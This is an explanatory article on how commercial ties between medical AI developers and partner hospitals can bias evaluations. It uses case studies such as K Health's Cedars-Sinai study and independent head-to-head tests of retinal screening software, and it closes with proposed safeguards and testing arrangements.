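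Direct funding was more common in tests of software that detects broken bones. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* found that the company behind the product had funded six of the 17 studies. Public money seems to be more important at earlier stages of development. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 review of systems designed with their users, found that most of the studies relied on public research grants. Four of the studies had authors who were shareholders, employees, directors or advisers of the company developing the system.

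In *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, Loghin, Popescu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI for fungal infections of the skin and nails. Conflicts of interest were most concentrated in studies that identified the fungus from molecular data, the area with the least independent verification.

### How a tie can change the result

A partner hospital is a convenient test site, but the product may work best there. Mayo Clinic and Microsoft agreed in 2026 to develop a healthcare model together. According to Athni, Mayo will validate it in clinical practice before Microsoft distributes it to other health systems. If most of the training data come from Mayo, a good result there will be weak evidence that the model works at other hospitals.

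The people who use the product in the test may also be unusually good at using it. Staff who helped to build it know which inputs cause errors and when to ignore its advice, and they can call the engineers if something breaks. Extra training has a similar effect, so a clinic that buys AI Consult without the coaching that Penda gave its clinicians should expect a smaller benefit than the one reported in the 2025 study. IDx avoided this problem by recruiting inexperienced camera operators.

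Each exclusion is easy to justify on its own, because there is usually something wrong with the scan or the record. In the ProAI prostate study, most of the men excluded from the software's results for one dataset had significant cancer, and the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Researchers with no stake in ProAI might have made the same choices, but they would have had less reason to be satisfied with them.

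Judges who know which answers came from the AI may mark them more generously. The AI can also influence the reference standard, as it did in one company-funded fracture study that combined the software's output with radiologists' reports. The reviewers rated this study and one other at high risk of bias, and the two had a pooled sensitivity of 98%, compared with 87% in the six studies at low risk. But a study without company funding also used the AI to help set its reference standard, so the mistake isn't confined to developers and their partners.

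The AI will look better if the clinicians it is compared with work under a handicap. The fracture review cites an earlier meta-analysis in which most studies gave clinicians no background information about the patient. A doctor in an emergency department would normally know how the patient fell and where it hurts. Developers have even less reason to compare their product with a rival's, and only ten of the 131 eye studies compared two or more products directly.

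Selective publication can inflate the evidence even if every study is sound. Suppose many hospitals each test the same product, whose true sensitivity is 85%, on 100 ill patients. By chance alone, their results will have a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. If only the hospitals with above-average results publish them, the published average will be about 88%. With 25 ill patients per hospital, it will be about 91%.

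It is hard to tell how often this happens, because unpublished tests leave little trace. The eye review found no peer-reviewed evidence for seven of its 36 products and only one study for each of another eight. The manufacturers of the seven may have kept their test results private or run no tests. Only the FDA had published summaries of the clinical evidence behind its approvals, and just three of the 36 products had FDA approval.

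Contracts can also limit what researchers disclose. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its source code, but a broad confidentiality clause might also cover the product's error rate. Some tests of retinal software have left the vendors unnamed, so a hospital can't use the results to avoid the worst product.

Keeping the data private can prevent outsiders from checking a claim. In *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined Apple's claim that a model could estimate people's ages with an average error of 2.9 years from a pulse signal, which a sensor records by shining light into the skin. The researchers tried to reproduce the result with data from UK Biobank, a large health research database, but did only slightly better than predicting the average age for everyone. Apple may have had better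 data or a better model. Without access to either, outside researchers cannot tell whether the original claim is true.

### K Health and Cedars-Sinai

K Health makes software that interviews patients by chat and suggests diagnoses and treatments to their doctors. Cedars-Sinai, a large medical centre in Los Angeles, invested in the company in 2023 and agreed to use its technology, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot K Health picks up $59M in fresh funding*. The two developed a virtual clinic, Cedars-Sinai Connect, through a joint venture. Cedars-Sinai therefore had an interest in the software's success as both an investor and a partner in the clinic.

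*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the software at this clinic. K Health sponsored the study and employed eight of the 11 authors. Its employees helped extract and analyse the data and judge the cases. Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University supervised the statistical analysis and, with two Cedars-Sinai doctors, led the interpretation and writing. K Health reviewed the draft for confidential information but, according to the paper, did not influence the conclusions.

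The paper gives two different accounts of who designed the study. According to the statement about the sponsor's role, Zeltzer and Joshua Pevnick of Cedars-Sinai were responsible for the design. The list of author contributions credits eight people with it, including six K Health employees but not Pevnick. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), a press release, calls the study "Cedars-Sinai-led". It mentions the joint venture and K Health's funding, but not the hospital's investment in the company.

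The study compared the AI's initial recommendations with the doctors' final decisions in 461 visits. The AI used the patient's chat answers and medical record, and the doctor then saw the patient by video. Doctors could read the AI's advice by scrolling down, but nobody recorded whether they did. Four experienced doctors acted as judges, with two or three of them scoring each case they reviewed. They reviewed every visit in which the AI and the doctor had differed, and a random sample of the rest. After weighting for the sampling, the results were:

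| Rating | AI | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor in 11.3%. They scored the same in the rest.

The choice of visits favoured the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues excluded 290 of the clinic's 1,023 visits for acute symptoms in the study period because earlier work had not shown the AI to be highly accurate for those symptoms. They excluded another 133 because the AI had withheld its usual recommendations, which it does when it is uncertain whether a patient needs emergency care. They reported these exclusions openly, and withholding advice in doubtful cases is sensible, but someone still had to treat those 133 patients. If those visits counted against the AI, its share of optimal recommendations would fall from 77% to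 about 60%. The equivalent figure for the doctors is unknown because nobody scored their decisions in those visits.

The judges also knew which recommendations came from the AI. The AI's net lead over the doctors was about 44 of the 461 visits, so it would disappear if the judges had preferred the AI in 22 visits where the doctor deserved the higher score. Zeltzer and colleagues explain that blinding was difficult because the two sets of recommendations had different formats. The researchers who tested o1 at Beth Israel dealt with a similar problem by having a language model put every list into the same format.

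The judges' final scores agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76, but their agreement before discussion must have been lower. Whenever two judges differed by more than one level, a third joined them to discuss the case before they recorded their final scores. This happened in 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the doctor had differed.

The rating scale may have helped the AI too. To earn the top rating, a recommendation had to follow clinical guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into the software. The AI did best on urinary symptoms, where the judges often faulted doctors for treating patients without ordering the recommended urine tests. These visits made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's net lead. Following the guidelines may well be better for patients, but the researchers did not check how the patients fared afterward.

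Some features of the study worked against the AI. Patients sometimes changed their account during the video visit, and the doctor could respond while the AI's recommendation stayed the same. The doctors could also see the patient and correct a wrong diagnosis.

The study is reasonable evidence that the software usually gives sound advice about common complaints when it is confident enough to give any. It is much weaker evidence that the software is better than doctors, and it cannot show whether doctors make better decisions when they use the software. Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. K Health, however, describes the study on its website as showing that experts preferred the AI's guidance, "providing doctors with AI-superpowers".

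### Whether ties inflate results

One way to look for bias is to compare studies with and without company money. The fracture review did this for software working alone:

| | Company-funded (4 studies) | Other or no funding (11 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 94% (89% to 97%) | 89% (82% to 94%) |
| Pooled specificity (95% confidence interval) | 86% (83% to 90%) | 90% (87% to 93%) |

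In the funded studies, the software found more of the fractures but also raised more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, and the reviewers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total in both groups, 180 and 179 percentage points. One would expect this if the funded studies had used lower thresholds, rather than software that was better at telling broken bones from healthy ones.

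The reference standard may explain much of the gap in sensitivity between the funded and unfunded studies. Two studies checked the software against CT scans or CT reports, which can show fractures that an X-ray misses. Their sensitivities were 42% and 72%, the lowest in the review, and neither had company funding. If all the studies carry equal weight, removing these two raises the unfunded group's pooled sensitivity to about 92%, two percentage points below the funded group's. The funded studies could still be biased, since a developer might prefer the easier reference standard. But a comparison of 15 studies can't show whether the pattern is deliberate or a coincidence.

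Another approach is to compare tests by a model's own authors with tests by other people. Siontis and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, followed 127 newly published models for predicting patients' risks. Researchers had tested only 32 (25%) on outside patients, and entirely different authors had done so for only 22 (17%). The median AUC fell by 0.04 when the development and testing teams shared authors and by 0.05 when they did not.

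If authors greatly exaggerated their models' performance in later tests, the gap between these two figures should be larger. This is only partly reassuring, because the finding concerns authorship rather than money, few of the models had an outside test, and authors may have left their worst results unpublished. It is clearer that accuracy falls when a model is tested on new patients, whoever runs the test. The AUC dropped by at least 0.03 for 19 models and did not rise by that much for any.

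Older evidence on computer systems that advise clinicians suggests a much larger effect. A review published in 2005 found that the systems improved clinicians' performance in 74% of trials whose authors had developed the software, but in only 28% of the other trials (p = 0.001). This difference could be due to bias, or to developers being better at installing their own software and persuading colleagues to use it. In the second case, the benefit was real but might not carry over to other hospitals. These systems also predate modern machine learning.

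Research outside AI is also mixed. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of hand surgery trials, found positive main results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.503). The review contrasts this result with earlier work on surgical trials, which found that industry-funded studies more often favoured the sponsor.

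Single examples can be more dramatic but are harder to interpret. Loghin and colleagues describe an AI tool whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.75 on re-evaluation. A drop like this could come from an inflated first result, harder cases in the second test, or both, so subtracting a fixed amount from a company-funded study's reported accuracy cannot correct it.

Ties could also affect how researchers describe their results. Spin means presenting findings so that a product seems more beneficial than the data justify. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, examined 423 medical AI studies published in 2023. In 56%, the abstract's conclusion focused selectively on statistically significant results. In 24%, researchers made recommendations for clinical practice although the study had no external validation. Strong statements such as "clearly shows" appeared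 in 71%, but this figure is less informative because some strong statements are justified.

Yuan and Tan do not break down these results by funding, so they can't show whether authors with commercial ties use more spin. University researchers also benefit from exciting papers. A hospital considering a product should read the methods and results of a study even if nobody involved had a financial tie.

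### The case for partner-run tests

The strongest practical reason to involve a partner is its access to patients' records, which hospitals can't freely share with outsiders, even for a good purpose. The data from the K Health study identify patients, so they are not public. Researchers can request a version without identifying details to repeat the analysis, but they need approval from Cedars-Sinai's ethics board.

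Partners also know how the hospital works. The Toronto researchers traced their kidney model's failure to a change in file format. An outside evaluator who knew the model less well might have reported the failure correctly but not found how to fix it. Athni suggests that joint development can make products fit clinical work better and let hospitals test them in stages during development, instead of relying on old records.

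Someone also has to protect patients during a test in live care. At Beth Israel, a doctor watched each AMIE chat and could stop it. Hospital staff can examine a patient, read the full record and arrange treatment, which a remote evaluator usually can't do.

Memorial Sloan Kettering argued that no single institution could pay for a programme on the scale of Paige's. This is a good reason to accept a company's money, but it doesn't explain why the hospital's leaders needed personal stakes. According to ProPublica, hospital officials said that some board members invested only after attempts to attract outside investors had failed.

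Researchers with ties to a developer sometimes publish unfavourable results. The Toronto team and Google researchers both reported problems with their own software, and Penda's clinics hosted the second trial of AI Consult, which found no clear benefit to patients. But the Toronto team had repaired its model by the time it published, and Google had already changed the study protocol in Thailand. Developers have less to lose by publishing a fault they have fixed than one that would stop them selling a product.

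A hospital partner offers most of its advantages even if it does not control the whole test. It can supply the records, install the software and look after the patients without choosing the threshold, judging the AI's answers or deciding whether to publish.

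## Independent testing and other safeguards

People with no stake in a product can run the test to keep the developer's interests out of it, ideally comparing several rival products at once. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested retinal software from five companies this way. They used 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans screened for eye disease in Seattle or Atlanta. Each company sent locked software on a workstation, and the researchers ran it without an internet connection and wiped the machine afterwards.

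### Seven systems without names

The seven algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, when compared with the original grades from the veterans' health service. The service refers patients with any retinopathy, even a single tiny bleed, which makes the lowest sensitivity less alarming. The results for advanced disease are more worrying. In the 735 visits that specialists regraded, one product, algorithm A, missed about 26% of the patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, while the original graders missed none. Six of the seven algorithms were significantly worse than the graders on sensitivity, specificity or both.

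UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* names the companies as Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI, but the published results identify the algorithms only by the letters A to G. Lee and colleagues say they agreed to this anonymity to encourage companies to take part. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) write in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* that the vendors requested it.

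Buyers could learn that regulatory approval did not guarantee good performance, since every algorithm was approved somewhere or already in clinical use. But the results were anonymous, so buyers could not tell which product to avoid, and a clinic that already used software from one of the five companies could not tell whether it was algorithm A. The makers of the better algorithms also got no credit for them. Even with anonymity, only five of the 23 companies that the researchers invited took part.

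### The English comparison

Companies could take part in a later English study only if they agreed to be named, and eight of 25 did. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested the eight companies' products on 1.2 million images and reported the results in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. The images came from all of the roughly 200,000 visits to the North East London Diabetic Eye Screening Programme in 2021 and 2022. The National Health Service (NHS) and two charities paid for the study, and none of the researchers reported a financial tie to any of the companies.

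Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, describe how the platform worked:

1. The researchers gave each company 6,268 sample images from earlier patients, without diagnoses, so that it could check that its software could read them.
2. The company packaged its software to run offline and sent it to the researchers.
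3. The researchers ran the software on the sample images on a secure hospital server and compared the output with the company's own. Software whose results didn't match went back for repair.
4. They then ran each product on the full set of images, which never left the server.
5. A separate team matched the software's answers to the human grades, which the hospital had stored elsewhere.

The companies never saw the test images or the grades, so they could not tune their products to either. The software ran offline, so it could not send images out or receive an unannounced update during the test. The check in step 3 also protected the companies by showing that a poor result did not come from a faulty installation. The check could not show whether a company sells the same version that it submitted.

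The table gives sensitivity for three grades of disease that the programme refers for further assessment. Maculopathy is damage to the central part of the retina. The last two columns show how often each product flagged people with no retinopathy, and how many visits would still need a human grader if the software graded first.

| Product | Mild, with maculopathy | Moderate to severe | Proliferative | False alarms, no retinopathy | Visits needing a grader |
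|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 74% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 65% |
| OphtAI | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34% |
| DRISTi | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 50% |
| Remidio | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28% |
| MONA | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 23% |
| Retmarker | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 33% |

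Buyers can use these figures because they name the products. EyeArt found almost as much disease as NEC's software with less than half the false alarms, so a programme would need another reason, such as price, to prefer NEC. Choosing between EyeArt and MONA is harder. On these images, MONA would have spared graders about 52,000 more visits than EyeArt but missed about 3,400 more cases, nearly all of them mild retinopathy with maculopathy. It would also have missed about 50 more cases of proliferative disease.

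Sensitivity for all referable grades combined ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. MONA and Retmarker fell just short of the 85% that the English programme expects of its human graders. Also sending everyone with poor eyesight to a grader raised the lowest sensitivity to 87%, but increased the smallest share of visits needing a grader from 23% to 35%.

### Human graders as the standard

The reference standard was the programme's own final grade. One trained grader looks at every patient's images. A second grader checks all the patients in whom the first found retinopathy, but only 10% of those the first cleared, and a third grader settles disagreements. If the first grader misses disease and no second grader checks that patient, software that detects the disease has its correct result counted as a false positive.

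Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as the first graders at detecting moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, but this depends on how detection is defined. They counted the software as correct if it flagged any retinopathy, but counted the graders as correct only if they judged it serious enough to refer, which the graders did in 95.4% of moderate-to-severe cases and 95.8% of proliferative ones. If noticing any retinopathy also counts for the graders, their figures rise to 99.4% and 98.4%, and only EyeArt and NEC did at least as well on both.

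The higher figures overstate the graders' sensitivity, though, because most of their misses went unchecked. The graders overlooked about 23 of the 3,881 known moderate-to-severe cases. If all 23 were found by a random 10% check, the graders actually missed about 230, and their sensitivity was about 94%. The study is therefore strong evidence that the better products come close to human graders on serious disease, but it can't settle whether the products or the graders perform better.

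### Results by ethnicity and age

The researchers chose a sample of 200,000 visits to estimate sensitivity for proliferative disease about as precisely in Black patients as in white and South Asian patients. The products could still be more accurate in some of these groups than in others.

For the two more serious grades, each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups, though it varied by up to seven points between age groups. Other results varied more. Retmarker detected 88% of all referable cases in white patients and 80% in Black patients. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 36% of white patients and 48% of Black patients, while DRISTi flagged 54% of white patients and 38% of Black patients. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90% in patients under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or over.

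Moorfields Eye Hospital's announcement of the results, *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, says the algorithms "performed consistently well across different ethnicity groups". That is reasonable for serious disease but overstates their performance in other cases. Differences in false alarm rates between ethnic groups matter less if a human checks every flagged image, because patients flagged by mistake get the examination they would have had anyway.

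### Companies that stayed away

Seventeen of the 25 companies did not take part. The missing products include IDx-DR and Google's software, which have both featured heavily in research on retinal AI. Some companies said they withdrew because they weren't confident their software would do well on the London images. Others could not deliver in time or run their software offline.

The refusals do not bias the result for any product that took part, so a hospital considering EyeArt can use EyeArt's figures. But they make the eight products tested a poor guide to retinal AI in general. Their average sensitivity for referable disease was about 91%. If the other 17 averaged 80%, the average for all 25 would be about 83.5%, and readers of the study would not know. A buyer as large as the NHS could solve this by refusing to consider any product whose maker declines an independent test.

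Studies that compare many products can still be small or have ties to companies. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested more algorithms than either of the larger studies, but on only 156 patients. It used a handheld camera made by Optomed, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. The English study also invited Optomed to take part with its own AI.

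### What stored images leave unproved

*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out the evidence that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British governments, looks for before AI enters the eye programme. Macdonald and colleagues wrote it before the London results appeared, and several of them also worked on the London study. They value independent comparisons on stored images, but point out that these test only the software, while patients depend on the whole programme.

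If software filters the images before graders see them, the programme finds only the cases that both detect:

programme's sensitivity = software's sensitivity × graders' sensitivity for the cases it flags

If the software flags 98% of cases and graders recognise 96% of those, the programme's sensitivity is about 94%. A filter can therefore only lose cases, unless it also makes the graders better at recognising them. It might, because they would have fewer images to read. But they might also rely too heavily on the software's output, or grow careless after a long run of false alarms. Testing the software on stored images can't show which of these happens.

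A live test is also needed to check whether the software connects properly to the programme's computers, whether it leads to more hospital referrals and longer waits for people who need treatment, and whether some groups of patients trust it less than others and stop attending. The cost also needs a new estimate. An earlier British evaluation found that two older systems saved money but gave fewer patients the correct result, largely because of false alarms.

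Macdonald and colleagues describe a possible sequence of three studies: a large test on stored images, a silent trial within the programme, and a live comparison of screening with and without the software. The live comparison could randomise patients or whole screening sites. As a precaution, graders could at first check more than the usual 10% of patients whom the software clears. The committee does not insist on a trial that measures blindness, because doctors already know how each grade of retinopathy tends to progress. Researchers can combine that knowledge with measured changes in detection and referral to estimate the effect on sight.

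By these criteria, the London study completes the first step. Moorfields' announcement nevertheless describes the platform as "proven safe for NHS", and there is some direct support for this. Among 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, each product missed between five and 24 visits that had led to an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy. That is reassuring about what the software overlooks, but it can't show what graders and patients will do once it is in use.

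Live trials can also reveal benefits that tests on stored images would miss. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend specialist follow-up.

### Safeguards for tests that partners run

Most products will never go through a test like the one in London, and live studies will always need a hospital's cooperation. When a developer and its hospital partner run the test themselves, each of the following safeguards addresses a particular error.

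| Safeguard | Error it prevents or exposes | Error it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration before the first patient | Burying a test or quietly changing its main outcome | Poor design |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | Choosing thresholds, exclusions or subgroups to suit the results | A plan that favours the product from the start |
| Outside statistician | Selective or mistaken analysis | Wrong diagnoses in the data supplied |
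| Outside data custodian | Tuning to the test cases or removing awkward ones | A set of cases unlike the intended patients |
| Blinded adjudication | Marking the AI's answers more generously | Mistakes that the experts share with the AI |
| Right to publish | A company's veto over bad news | Researchers' reluctance to upset a partner |
| Named product version | Crediting one version with another's results | Worse performance after an update |

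Registration and a fixed plan are useful mainly because outsiders can compare what researchers said they would do with what they did. Fajtl and colleagues, for example, planned to use statistical models to test whether each product performed differently between groups of patients. In the results paper, the team instead compared the percentages in graphs and summaries. The change is defensible, because even trivial differences can be statistically significant in 200,000 visits, but readers can judge it only because the team had published its plan.

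The right to publish needs careful wording in the contract. A company can reasonably ask for a month to check a draft for trade secrets, as long as it can't alter the findings or delay the paper further. The London researchers signed confidentiality agreements about the companies' software when asked, and still published every product's results by name.

Naming the software version tested seems the easiest safeguard, but the London study's product list gives version numbers for only three of the eight products (EyeArt, DRISTi and OphtAI). A hospital offered Retmarker today can't tell from that list whether it would get the version the researchers tested.

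If a partnership can bring in only one outsider, the best choice is probably a data custodian who also runs the locked model, because nobody can restore a validation set once the developer has tuned the product to it. A doubtful analysis is easier to fix, since another statistician can repeat it later. The custodian should record every case and every run, including failed runs.

### Good reporting and good design

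Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should disclose. Four of them cover most of the studies that a buyer of medical AI will meet:

- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It asks, among other things, how researchers chose the patients and established the correct diagnosis.
- TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test models for predicting a patient's risk.
- DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in live care, including how clinicians used the system and what went wrong.
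- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. It asks for the software's version, how staff handled its inputs and outputs, and an analysis of its errors.

In 2024 Martindale and colleagues checked 65 randomised trials of AI against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline and found that the typical trial reported 90% of the items. Only ten of the trials said they had used the guideline. The items most often left out included the software's version and access to the software or its code, so a trial can score 90% and still omit what matters most to a buyer. Reviews of accuracy studies have found more basic gaps, such as missing counts of correct and incorrect results.

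A study can be fully reported and still be badly designed. In the comparison of K Health's software with doctors, the researchers disclosed that the judges knew which answers came from the AI, which lets readers discount the result but doesn't remove the bias. The London test was well designed, but its report left out version numbers. A checklist helps readers find a study's weaknesses, but they still have to decide how serious those are.

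### Who pays for the test

Independent testing is slow. In London, it took 96 to 460 days from inviting a company to having its software installed and checked, and up to 105 days to process the images for a single product. Hospitals and commercial firms can spread this work across many products by testing them on the same records. In a 2024 *JAMA* article, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of American "assurance laboratories" to do so. Mayo Clinic has offered developers a testing service of this kind.

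The value of such a service to buyers depends heavily on its contracts:

| Who pays | Who normally sees the results | Whether the payer can withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, then anyone it chooses to show | Yes, unless the contract requires publication |
| A hospital considering the product | That hospital | Yes, and its licence may forbid sharing them |
| A public body or charity | Everyone, if the researchers publish | Less easily, though the researchers may agree to hide names |

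Developer-funded testing is the easiest to expand because companies already budget for evidence. But a company can pay several laboratories to test the same product and show buyers only the best report, which will probably overstate the product's performance even if every laboratory has done honest work. A laboratory that depends on repeat business also has a reason to be lenient when a result is borderline.

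A hospital that runs a testing service may have a conflict of interest. Mayo, for example, is developing a healthcare model with Microsoft, so a rival developer could reasonably ask who at Mayo would see its results. Even a public platform can develop a conflict. The London team hopes to build a national service that hosts approved algorithms and returns their results to screening centres. If the same organisation approved the algorithms and ran the service, it would have a reason to avoid finding out that one of them had stopped working well.

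Developers can pay for tests without controlling the results if the laboratory publicly lists every test before it starts, with the product's name and version, and publishes the result by a fixed date whether the product passes or fails. The laboratory should charge the same fee either way. It should publish sensitivity, specificity and the number of unusable cases instead of a seal of approval, because a product that suits a programme with many graders may not suit one with very few.
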